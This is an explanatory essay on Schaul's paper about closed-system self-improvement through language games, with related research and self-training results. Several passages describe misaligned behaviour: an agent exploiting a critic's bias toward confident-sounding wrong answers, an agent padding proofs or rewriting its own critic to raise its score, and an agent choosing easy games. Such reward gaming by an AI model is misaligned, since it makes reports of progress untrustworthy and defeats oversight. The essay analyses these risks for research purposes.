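# Tom Schaul's "Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games"

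## The question the paper asks and the terms it uses

In the short paper *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks whether an AI system could keep improving without limit and without outside help. Schaul imagines a system that its builders set up once and then seal, so that it gets no new data, human corrections or results from outside experiments. Schaul grants that the question "seems paradoxical at first" but answers that such improvement is possible in principle, provided that the feedback inside the system keeps matching what people wanted, the data are broad enough and there is enough computing power.

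Much of the argument comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program (the agent) acts and receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it did, and a learning rule then makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent's actions also affect what it encounters next, so it partly creates its own training data. For example, a chess program that starts to favour opening with the queen's pawn will get queen's pawn games to learn from.

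In self-play, one program takes both sides of a game. The rules determine who wins, and the opponent gets stronger as the player does. Programs that learned at least partly in this way have reached or passed human level at Go, chess, StarCraft II and Diplomacy. Once a program has the rules of Go, self-play needs no further outside input, so closed systems can already improve at board games. The open question is whether something similar could work for the much wider range of things people do with language.

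The obvious candidate for the learner is a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous collection of human writing to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Both steps depend on data that humans have to supply.

### Human data and open-endedness

Schaul starts from that dependence. He writes that human data, labels and preferences "can only scale so far", and that on the way to superhuman AI there must be a tipping point after which most of a system's improvement comes from the system itself. In 2024, few systems had reached that point.

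Schaul and seven co-authors had already made a related case that June in a position paper, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024). They warned that high-quality text and images for training might soon run out, and that ever larger fixed datasets alone were unlikely to produce endless discovery. They also reasoned that, since individuals and societies build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, a system that outdoes every human across a wide range of tasks must be capable of it too.

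They also gave "open-ended" an exact meaning, which depends on who is watching. A system turns out a sequence of artifacts, which might be aircraft designs or strategies for a game. An observer studies them in order and keeps a statistical model that predicts the ones to come. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

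- Novel: for every t and every T > t there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning at time t will always find something harder to predict further on.
- Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the history makes any later artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random static lacks novelty, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching it to new and unrelated kinds of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the output isn't learnable.

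AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. But it was open-ended only within Go. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, was broader, but its novelty began to level off sooner, after about a month of training, because the tasks were not rich enough and the network was not large enough. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended over a one-month horizon.

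In the June paper, Hughes and colleagues expected a superhuman system to create and refine its own explanations "in interaction with a source of evidence", which could be outside the system. Schaul asks what remains possible when all the evidence has to come from inside the system.

The worry about data persists. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list the "data wall" first among possible bottlenecks. They think simulation and model-generated data may reduce it to something that slows progress but doesn't stop it.

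### The author and the kind of text

Schaul is a senior staff research scientist at DeepMind in London. He works mainly on reinforcement learning, and he worked on the program that reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II. Before joining DeepMind, he completed a doctorate under Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of self-improving programs, and a postdoc in Yann LeCun's lab at New York University.

Schaul submitted the paper to a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on language games and AI, and calls it a position paper in the abstract for the talk. It reports no experiments. The paper aims to clarify terms and frame a discussion about the long run, and Schaul expressly sets aside new algorithms, a survey of earlier work and what is feasible soon. Schaul describes a fully closed system as "the clearest but not the most practical" case. The argument depends heavily on its definitions, so a reader who rejects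 one of them can reject much of what follows.

### System, agent, observer and proxy

Schaul's closed system changes over time and has no inputs or outputs. Its builders can put anything into it before it starts, including a language model already trained on text from across the internet, but they cannot add information later.

The agent is the part of the system that learns. It exchanges inputs and outputs with the rest of the system. Schaul draws its boundary around whatever an outsider can assess without ambiguity. Some of its elements never change, such as code it cannot modify. Others, such as the momentary activity of a neural network, disappear at the end of each episode. Only the learned elements, mainly the network's weights, preserve improvements from one episode to the next.

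The observer is outside the system and judges the agent's performance. If the tasks that matter come up naturally, it can watch the agent at work. Otherwise, it can clone the agent and run tests of its choice on the clone. Neither method sends information back into the system, so the observer might know exactly what is going wrong and be unable to correct it.

The agent must therefore learn from a proxy, a signal inside the system that stands in for the observer's judgement. The proxy can be a reward function, a critic (a mechanism that scores the agent's outputs) or a stored set of human preferences. I think the separation between observer and proxy is the most consequential choice in the set-up, because the signal that drives learning is now distinct from the standard that defines success.

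In Schaul's example, the observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unproved in 2024. The agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The system also contains a program that checks proofs, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a second collection, empty at first, for lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones). The proxy is a reward of one point for each new verified proof of a statement in the first collection. Over time, the agent may learn to break hard theorems into parts and write reusable lemmas, adding to the verified results until they include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Schaul concedes that mathematics is a favorable case, since a proof checker removes most of the difficulty of feedback.

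### From improvement to Socratic learning

Schaul then gives four definitions, each narrower than the one before. He calls a system and its observer together an improvement process if the agent's performance keeps increasing, so the same system can be improving for one observer but not for another. Some improvement processes level off, and Schaul calls those that never do open-ended, citing Hughes and colleagues. Their June paper uses the word for output that stays novel and learnable, whereas Schaul uses it for performance that keeps rising. A system could presumably achieve the first without the second. The Riemann example does not fit the definitions perfectly either. Its observer asks a yes-or-no question, so performance in the strict sense rises only once, at the end, and the steady progress before that appears only in the proxy.

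Self-improvement also requires that the agent's own outputs influence what it later learns from, as they do in self-play. A model trained on a fixed set of text in a fixed order may improve, but this isn't self-improvement because its outputs don't affect what it trains on next.

In recursive self-improvement, an agent's outputs return to it as inputs of the same kind. A robot in a simulator does not meet this requirement, because it sends out motor commands and takes in images, and the environment turns one into the other. The mathematical agent does meet it, since it can later read the lemmas it writes. Inputs and outputs need only overlap in kind, so an agent might write only code but read code, plain English and records of what happened when the code ran.

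Socratic learning is recursive self-improvement in which the shared medium is language. Schaul chooses language because people carry out or express a vast range of mental work in it, it can hold both concrete and abstract ideas, and it can be extended from within, as when mathematicians developed formal notation out of ordinary speech. Schaul also relies on the philosopher David Chalmers for the view that thinking may not need grounding in the senses. The choice of language depends on this premise, because if understanding did require sight or touch, a system confined to text would start with a handicap that deliberation could not remove. Schaul sees early glimpses of such recursion in a method that evolves its own prompts, a Minecraft agent with a library of programs it has written, and the "AI Scientist", which generates research papers and reviews them.

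The name "Socratic learning" refers to Socrates' way of seeking knowledge through question and answer, without making observations. Schaul imagines a growing circle of philosophers, perhaps starting with Socrates and his disciples, who deliberate undisturbed for millennia. He asks what knowledge and wisdom they might have produced by now. To fit the paper's definitions, the circle keeps one spokesperson, whom the observer can question and whose statements the observer judges.

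The picture works well for mathematics or logic, because a great deal follows from what the philosophers already know and they need only time to work it out. It is less persuasive for chemistry, where two rival theories may both be consistent with everything the circle knew on the first day, so more talk will not settle which is true. The story also has a small flaw, since newcomers to a growing circle would bring experience from outside unless they had grown up within it. Schaul uses the philosophers to help readers imagine the process, and the example does not show that the process would stay on course.

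### Two meanings of recursive self-improvement

In public debate, "recursive self-improvement" usually refers instead to AI that helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky later reserved the term for improvement that increases a system's ability to improve, rather than its skill at some task. Genewein and colleagues follow this tradition and use the term for AI that speeds up its own research and development.

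A system can be recursive in either sense without being recursive in the other. An agent that reads and extends its own proofs under a fixed learning rule is recursive in Schaul's sense, though it may be no better at improving itself than when it started. An AI that designs a faster chip for its successor is recursive in the common sense but not in Schaul's, because a chip is not text that returns to the designer, and somebody has to manufacture it. Such research is also seldom closed. Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to wait for the results of experiments.

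Genewein and colleagues distinguish between improvement through better code and hardware designs, through reusable data (such as proofs, papers and software tools), and through specialisation within groups of AIs. Socratic learning is closest to improvement through data. The mathematical agent's store of lemmas is this kind of data. Genewein and colleagues cite self-play in chess and Go as a case where a system improved this way while its underlying design stayed fixed.

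Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, complain that the field uses the same terms for very different ambitions. They distinguish "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded. Schaul's set-up falls between the two, because the external observer has a fixed standard but the agent never sees it and can learn only from the proxy.

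Schaul uses a separate term, self-modification, for an agent that changes its own internals as well as the data it learns from. He blurs this distinction slightly in the abstract of a *second NeurIPS entry* for the paper, where he describes agents with matching inputs and outputs as "homoiconic", a programmers' word for languages in which code and data have the same form. In the full paper, he reserves the word for self-modification and treats matching inputs and outputs as the weaker requirement.

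Self-modification comes in degrees, depending on how much of itself an agent can inspect and alter. The most extreme agents can rewrite almost anything about themselves. One example is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Schaul argues that such agents have the highest potential, because whatever is fixed in an agent limits how good it can finally become. Making a fixed part changeable cannot lower that limit, since the agent could always restore the part's old value. This argument is about what an agent could attain, and Schaul adds that the dynamics of learning could keep it from getting there. Socratic learning doesn't require this kind of self-modification, because its agent can keep the same architecture and learning rule throughout and change only through what it learns from its own words.

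## The three conditions, and why feedback is the hardest

Schaul takes the three conditions (aligned feedback, broad data and enough computing power) from reinforcement learning. The first two determine whether self-improvement can work in principle, and the third whether it can work in practice.

### Feedback, coverage and scale

Without feedback, an agent would still change, but nothing would direct those changes toward improvement. The feedback has to be aligned, meaning that it keeps agreeing with the observer for as long as the process runs. It also has to carry enough information for the agent to learn in the time available, so rewards can't be too rare, late or noisy. A cook who got a single accurate mark at the end of a year's course would have little idea which dishes had earned it.

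Coverage requires that the agent keep learning from examples in every area the observer cares about. A self-improving agent can lose coverage because it produces much of its own data, so its habits can narrow the data, and the narrower data then strengthen those habits. The agent usually can't see the observer's test tasks, so its builders must set it up to explore by trying things whose value it doesn't yet know. For a system that works in language, this means producing new text indefinitely without losing variety. Schaul can easily imagine a model that starts from something as broad as the internet and never stops writing, but he warns that keeping its output from drifting or narrowing may be hard.

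Aligned feedback doesn't guarantee coverage, because it can only reward what the agent tries. Suppose a chess program plays a certain winning sacrifice once in a million games on average, and its chance of playing the move halves after every million games without it. Until the program first plays it, the expected number of attempts is one in the first million games, a half in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. Even over unlimited play, these add up to only two, so the program has an e⁻² chance, about 14%, of never trying the sacrifice, even though the rules of chess would have scored it correctly. A faster computer wouldn't help, since it would only play the same games sooner.

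Schaul treats scale as a temporary constraint. Given enough experience and computation, even fairly simple reinforcement learning algorithms have solved problems that once seemed out of reach. He also cites Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that using more computation has repeatedly worked better in AI than building in human knowledge. If computing power keeps growing, a system that is too slow today will be fast enough later, so Schaul leaves scale out of the rest of the analysis.

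Schaul's examples of success at scale are backgammon, Atari video games, Go, chess, shogi, StarCraft II and olympiad mathematics. In all of them a program can check whether the agent succeeded, so they are good evidence of what scale can do once feedback is no longer a problem. They are weak evidence about tasks like giving advice or writing history. Scaling also requires someone outside the system to add computers, which is consistent with the definition of a closed system only if hardware doesn't count as an input.

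Schaul concedes in a footnote that more computation is not always enough, because an agent must also learn efficiently enough to keep benefiting from scale without levelling off. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go from scratch. Language models start with broad competence but may be less efficient at learning beyond it.

### Necessary or sufficient

In the abstract, Schaul claims that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability "as long as" the three conditions hold, which makes them sufficient for mastery to be possible. But he titles the section that explains them "Three necessary conditions for self-improvement". That is a different claim, because an agent could meet all the necessary conditions and still fail to improve.

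Most of Schaul's reasoning supports the claim that the conditions are necessary. For both feedback and coverage, he describes what goes wrong when the condition fails. This shows only that they are necessary for lasting improvement, since a flawed proxy may agree with the observer for some time, and an agent that follows it will really improve until the two disagree. To show that the conditions are sufficient, he has little besides the record of reinforcement learning at scale, from which he infers that the eventual outcome "seems a foregone conclusion". Here he is generalising from successful projects in favourable domains. He nevertheless repeats the claim of sufficiency later in the paper, writing that with broad data and a robust, aligned critic, only resources limit how far the agent can improve.

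The stronger claim is also hard to refute, because the feedback has to be "sufficiently" aligned and the coverage "broad enough". If an agent stops improving despite a critic that seemed well aligned, a defender can always reply that the critic wasn't aligned enough. If "enough" means enough for the agent to succeed, the claim is true by definition.

Avoiding the circle requires a standard of alignment that can be checked before the outcome is known. Schaul comes close to one when he considers feedback that never ranks a preferred behaviour below a dispreferred one. A critic that gives every answer the same mark passes this test, so the standard also has to rule out such ties. A matching standard for coverage would require the agent to keep trying every behaviour open to it. If both standards are met, the number of behaviours is finite, and the agent remembers the highest-ranked one so far,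 it will end up with one that the observer likes best. This version is true and isn't circular, but it is modest, because an agent that can try everything in noughts and crosses still can't try every essay, and nobody has a critic that ranks all essays correctly.

The thesis is more substantial where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The rules of Go are short, yet they determine the winner of any game, including games far better than any human has played. A small proxy that the builders can get right may therefore guide an agent through a great deal of improvement. No comparable rule identifies good medical advice. To stay aligned on medicine, a proxy would need to contain, in some form, facts about the body that the agent can't deduce, and the builders would have to supply them. The claim of "any desired capability" is too strong unless the coverage condition also requires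 such facts to be in the system from the start.

### Why learning can't repair its own feedback

Since the observer can't intervene in the system, the builders have one chance to choose the proxy, and it has to work for an agent that will change in ways they can't foresee. Schaul says the most common failure is a poorly designed critic or reward function that becomes exploitable over time.

A reinforcement learning agent uses feedback to correct its behaviour, but it cannot correct the feedback itself. If it makes a bad move, it loses reward and plays differently next time. But if a critic slightly overrates long answers, training will correct many of the agent's faults while also teaching it to avoid short answers.

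The builders could let the critic learn too, but the system would then need another proxy to decide whether a change to the critic was an improvement, and that proxy would have the same problem. Schaul's proposed meta-critic, which judges whole games rather than single answers, can be less precise, but its judgments still have to match the observer's.

Language makes all this harder because the system needs a critic that can judge text. Well-defined measures, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, tend to cover only narrow tasks. More general methods, such as having an AI model grade the answers, can be exploited, especially once the agent writes text unlike what the grader was built to judge. Schaul concludes that no method of training language models in 2024 had a feedback mechanism good enough for Socratic learning.

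Next-token prediction is the first stage of that training. The model sees part of a real text and predicts the next word (or piece of a word). The lower the probability it gave to the actual next word, the larger the penalty. Schaul regards this feedback as grounded but not well enough aligned with how people later use the model. For example, a model that perfectly predicts an error-filled forum thread will predict the errors too. This feedback also can't guide a model beyond its training data, because a sentence nobody has written provides no actual next word to check a prediction against.

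Letting the model write its own key wouldn't help. Write θ for the model's parameters and p_θ(x) for the probability it gives to a text x. If it trains on texts drawn from its own output, the average push on its parameters is zero:

E[∇_θ log p_θ(x)] = 0, for x drawn from p_θ.

This is because the model already produces each text exactly as often as it predicts. Only random variation in the samples changes the model, and those changes don't systematically bring it closer to what the observer wants.

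When a model is trained on live human preferences, people compare its answers as it learns. Schaul counts their preferences as "aligned by definition" but notes that they rule out a closed system, since the judgements come from outside. The phrase is a little generous, since it holds only if these raters are the observer. If the observer wants true answers and the raters prefer confident ones, live preferences are another proxy for what the observer wants.

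Developers can also store past preferences in a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would favour. A reward model can run inside a sealed system, but in Schaul's view it can be exploited by the agent, may become misaligned in the long run, and is weak on answers unlike the ones it learned from.

A made-up example shows how a critic can fail without changing at all. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. When the agent is right half the time, 1,000 answers include 500 right ones, of which the critic accepts 450, and 500 wrong ones, of which it accepts 50. So 90% of the accepted answers are right. Then the agent moves on to harder tasks, where it is right only 5% of the time. The critic now accepts 45 of the 50 right answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, and only about 32% of what it accepts is right. In general, if a fraction p of the answers is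 right, the right share of accepted answers is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)),

which drops below a half when p drops below 10%.

Still, 32% is better than 5%, so an agent that learns to imitate the accepted answers would improve at first. If the critic's mistakes were random, the agent would keep improving, to 81% after a second round and 97% after a third. The danger is that the mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn.

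Suppose instead that the critic always accepts wrong answers of one kind, say those with a confident tone and a neat layout, and that a tenth of the wrong answers are like this at the start. The first round goes as before, and the share of right answers rises from 5% to 32%. After that, all the agent's remaining wrong answers are of the kind the critic always accepts, while the critic still rejects a tenth of the right ones. The share of right answers therefore slips to 30% in the second round and is down to 14% by the eleventh. Over the same period, the share of answers the critic accepts climbs from 14% to 99%, so the agent would look nearly perfect if judged only by the critic.

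### The Riemann hypothesis in the paper and in 2026

Schaul's mathematical example works well because a confident tone has no effect on a proof checker. The checker could be Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The agent gets points only for new proofs of statements in the original collection, C. It can add lemmas of its own to the second collection, L, but these add to its score only when they help to prove something in C. Otherwise, the agent could collect points forever by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on.

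The builders could instead reward only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is all the observer wants. That reward would be perfectly aligned, but the agent would have nothing to learn from because it would score nothing until it succeeded. Points for lesser theorems would give it feedback along the way, but they are less closely connected to the goal. That connection could fail even with a flawless checker. If a second proof of the same theorem counts as "new", the agent can keep earning points by adding pointless steps to an old proof. Counting only the first proof of each theorem would prevent this. The choice of C matters too, because an agent given only geometry problems might never study the distribution of primes.

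The example sidesteps most of the feedback problem, as Schaul concedes in a footnote. It also shows that ignoring scale removes the case for learning. With unlimited computing power, a program that learned nothing could list every possible string of Lean code, shortest first, and check each one. If a proof existed in Lean, the program would eventually find it. The case for learning is one of efficiency, since a program that learns might find the proof in a practical amount of time.

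On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The feedback in this work closely resembled that in Schaul's example. Konstantin Kakaes, who writes Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, found that experts couldn't make sense of the outline Alpöge published with the code. One told him: "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to carry over to anything "you can definitely test". The result can't extend Schaul's argument much beyond that, because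 the hard cases for Socratic learning are those without a definite test.

Even here, verification took more than one run of the checker. Specialists had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Torres (2026) explains in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that this comparison guards against altered definitions that would make the statement trivially true. Several separately written checkers then examined an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. A sealed system would need comparable protection from the start, because an agent that found one flaw that let it prove a contradiction could then prove every statement in C.

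A checker also doesn't measure whether anyone has understood the proof. There was no human-readable paper, and Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) welcomed the result and repeated a message to students that understanding is the goal. An observer who wanted an explanation rather than a yes or no would have needed a different proxy.

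The work lacked closure because Alpöge chose the target and told Claude what it was, whereas the observer in Schaul's example never communicates its interest in the Riemann hypothesis to the agent. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge also describes guiding the work to the right setting, after which Claude began to outpace him. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. Kakaes judged in Quanta Magazine that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of its human guide. By contrast, most of the several hundred results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to Torres. Persiflage thought Alpöge's success surely owed something both to skill and to better models and more computing power, but couldn't say how much to each.

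New information also arrived along the way. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and Mowshowitz identifies its first entry as the Stepanov determinant, a result OpenAI had announced that day. A system cut off from outside information in September would not have received it.

Torres cites the mathematician Terence Tao's first impression that the proof draws on much of the Langlands program (a web of links between number theory and other fields) and of arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it used most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Schaul's rules allow this use of older mathematics, since the builders may load any existing knowledge before they seal the system. But it makes the proof evidence of how far AI can get when it starts with a great deal of knowledge. The proof also came from a collaboration on one problem, whereas Schaul's agent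 learns from each reward and should get better at proving theorems in general.

An earlier attempt came closer to a closed loop. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a related result in the attempt. The transcript in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* covers about three and a half hours of work by a sub-agent, an instance of Claude that was briefed by another instance to handle one part of the job. The sub-agent made no network calls. It found that the suggested approach didn't work, then reached its claim by a route that wasn't in the brief. A person was still running the wider session, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians, including Alpöge, examined the findings afterwards. The guided attempt succeeded where this more self-contained one failed, but three months of AI progress separate them, so guidance may not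 be the whole explanation.

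## Language games as the method, and the experiments since

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, such as giving orders, telling jokes or solving riddles. He called these activities language games. Schaul uses the term more narrowly, for a set of rules, expressible in code, that governs the interaction of one or more players who read and write text. The game must end, and each player then gets a score.

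Taboo is a simple example. One player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. A short program can check whether the clue broke the rules and whether the guess was right. Each round gives the system a new conversation to learn from and a score for how well it went. Debate, negotiation and role-play can take the same form. Games with several players may also help with coverage, because when one player finds a winning strategy, the others have an incentive to find a counter-strategy.

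Schaul calls games an almost tautological consequence of needing both data and feedback, since any way of generating interactive data with usable feedback fits the definition of a language game. The definition also covers bad games, such as one in which a critic gives points for flattery, so the proposal depends on which games the agent plays.

### Many games, and a critic to choose among them

Schaul doubts that his circle of philosophers could play any one game for millennia without narrowing. He proposes many narrow games instead, partly because they are easier to score. The scoring rule for Taboo can be written in a few lines of code, while nobody has a reliable rule for scoring good language use in general. A "meta-game" then schedules the games. If the builders can include a sample of the tasks the observer cares about, the meta-game can favour games that help with those tasks.

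No single game has to match the observer's wishes perfectly. A meta-critic can let the agent play a game for a while and then judge whether learning from it did more good than harm. Schaul also thinks it may be much easier to spot bad behaviour after it appears than to design games that prevent it.

A judge too inaccurate to mark individual answers could still recognise a useful game, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a judge correctly marks 60% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, and a game raises the share of good answers from 50% to 55%. The judge approves 50% of answers before the game and 51% after it. With 20,000 answers from each stage, that one-point rise is about twice the typical chance variation.

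The errors have to be random, as with a critic of single answers. Suppose another game teaches no skill but makes bad answers sound confident, so that the judge approves 50% of them instead of 40%. The overall approval rate rises from 50% to 55%, and the useless game looks five times as valuable as the useful one. Collecting more answers would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong verdict.

The meta-critic therefore moves the alignment problem up a level, where random errors matter less but a consistent bias matters as much as before. Schaul concedes that games do not avoid the problem. Judging games afterwards has another drawback: the agent has already learned from the bad ones, so the system would need saved copies of the agent to go back to.

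### Choosing games, inventing games and self-modification

In the basic proposal, something outside the agent picks the games. Schaul then considers telling the agent which game it is playing and letting it decide when to switch and which game to play next. He thinks this could improve results dramatically, but warns that the extra freedom could lead to collapse or misalignment. For example, an agent that scores well at easy games might stay with them.

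Since a game is code and the agent can write code, the agent could also invent games. It might start with variations on old ones, then combine them, and eventually create new ones. This brings back the coverage problem, because an agent could write thousands of games that all exercise the same skill. Schaul suggests filtering and prioritising the games, or arranging them into a curriculum.

An agent that both invents and chooses games is playing the whole meta-game of improving itself, which has no well-defined score. One candidate is learning progress, the rate at which the agent improves. Schaul leaves open whether using this score would preserve coverage and alignment. Learning progress can mislead, because an agent can improve quickly at something useless, such as memorising random digits.

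The last step is self-modification. The only obstacle Schaul names here is the dynamics of learning, but his argument about feedback implies another. If an agent can rewrite its critic, doing so may be the easiest way to raise its score.

Schaul drops the assumption that the system is closed when he considers a real superhuman system. He writes that designers will almost surely want to keep checking the process and will probably intervene during training. He suggests giving them a readable description of each game, the agent's learning curve in it, and control over how often the game comes up.

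### The case for keeping people in the loop

Wen, Wan and Zhang (2025), in *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, also back language games, but they expect closed loops to stagnate. They describe training as "data reproduction", in which a model produces text, a filter selects some of it, and the model trains on the selection. If the filter favours what the model already does well, the model mostly recombines what it knows.

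They define the model as trapped if the difference D(p_t, p_{t−1}) between the data selected in round t and in the round before never exceeds a small number δ. The model escapes if the average difference over many rounds stays above some threshold Δ.

These definitions measure change rather than improvement. A television that keeps switching to new kinds of static, as in the example from Hughes and colleagues, would escape the trap. A model that improved slowly and steadily could count as trapped, even though many small changes can add up to a large one. Wen and colleagues ask for targeted novelty, but their formula doesn't include it.

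Wen and colleagues' remedy is to let players swap roles, score games by several criteria at once and keep changing the rules, all of which a closed system could do. They also propose that people all over the world join the games. This would provide outside correction, because human disagreement would supply new data and human scrutiny would test the results. They give language games the top rating on every measure in a comparison with other training methods, but the ratings are their own and they report no experiment.

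### What models learn from games

*Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of learning from dialogue games. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on seven games, including Taboo and versions of Wordle, and held back eight others. In imitation training, the model learned to copy about 7,000 successful games played by various models. Preference training started from the imitation-trained model and used pairs of better and worse play. In interactive training, the model played each set-up eight times with copies of itself and learned from the scores.

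The game scores below are out of 100. Each is the share of games the model finished within the rules, multiplied by the quality of its play in those games.

| Training | Games it trained on | Unseen games | General knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 |
| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| Imitation, then preferences between whole dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 26.6 |
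| Imitation, then preferences between single turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 29.0 |
| Interactive | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| Imitation, then interactive | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 |

Imitation doubled the score on familiar games but lowered almost every other score in the table. Interactive training, the method closest to Schaul's proposal, helped less with familiar games but raised the score on unseen ones by nine points. The contrast may be partly due to the model's small size. With a 70-billion-parameter model, imitation raised the score on unseen games too, from 47.4 to 54.4. Horst and colleagues lacked the computing power to try interactive training at that size.

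In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on games improves a model's reasoning elsewhere. One model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game, with only a win, draw or loss as feedback. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning had risen from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Models with more prior training gained less: 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a model already trained in reasoning.

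The rules and scores here could all be part of a closed system, with the observer running the reasoning tests from outside. Training the model to win at poker served as a useful proxy, even though the tests don't measure poker skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model carried habits of thought from the games over to the tests. Late in training, it worked through cases one by one in 72% of the games they analysed and 71% of the mathematics solutions.

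Even correct scores needed adjusting, because the player who moves first in noughts and crosses has an advantage. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each result with the usual result for that place in the turn order. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its test average fell from 44% to 40%. The games also offer limited room for growth, since two perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses.

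### When the model writes its own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried a modest version of the agent that invents games. Their model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out a missing piece, which can be the output, a suitable input or the program, and Python checks the answer.

The model also earns a reward for inventing the task. If it solves the task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward is 1 − s, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. A task it solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125. The rule therefore favours tasks the model can barely solve.

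Without outside tasks, this training raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Python could be part of Schaul's closed system, as the proof checker is. Inventing tasks works well here because running a program in Python shows what it does, even if the program is unusual.

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed that check. Their model generates both the questions and the answers that it trains on. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero as the first "ungrounded" method of this kind. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base gained an average of 3.81 points on general tests after three rounds.

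The answer key may get worse as the questions get harder, but this doesn't always happen. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model's self-made labels improved over three rounds even as the problems became more difficult, though the method had some correctly labelled problems to learn from.

### A closed loop without an answer key

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested what a model can do with only itself and a list of questions without answers. This setup is stricter than Schaul's definition, which allows a proof checker or Python inside the system. Their ICML paper mainly used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from their statements. The puzzles have exact solutions, so the researchers could measure how much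 worse the model did without them.

The same model solved the puzzles and judged the answers. It wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts approved it and as wrong if at least 60% rejected it, and the researchers discarded the rest. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely. The model initially trained on puzzles with two or three characters, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

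Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, started at 31.0%. It reached 40.7% after one round of self-training, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. Moving on to harder puzzles in the second round gave 44.8%, the best result from self-training. When trained with the true answers, it reached 46.6% after one round and 53.3% after two.

Qi and colleagues put the remaining gap at 8 to 13 points, but the upper figure compares one round of self-training with two rounds on true answers. With equal numbers of rounds, the gap is about 6 points after one round and 8.5 after two. The 44.1%, however, makes self-training look too good, because it is the best of four third-round runs with different approval thresholds, and a sealed system would not have known which one to keep. The other three runs ended below the 43.3% from the round before.

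The model did become a better judge, which made its labels more reliable. Qi and colleagues gave it 100 answers, half of them right. Before training, it accepted 47, of which 26 (55%) were right. After one round, it accepted 40, of which 31 (78%) were right, but it still rejected 19 of the 50 right answers.

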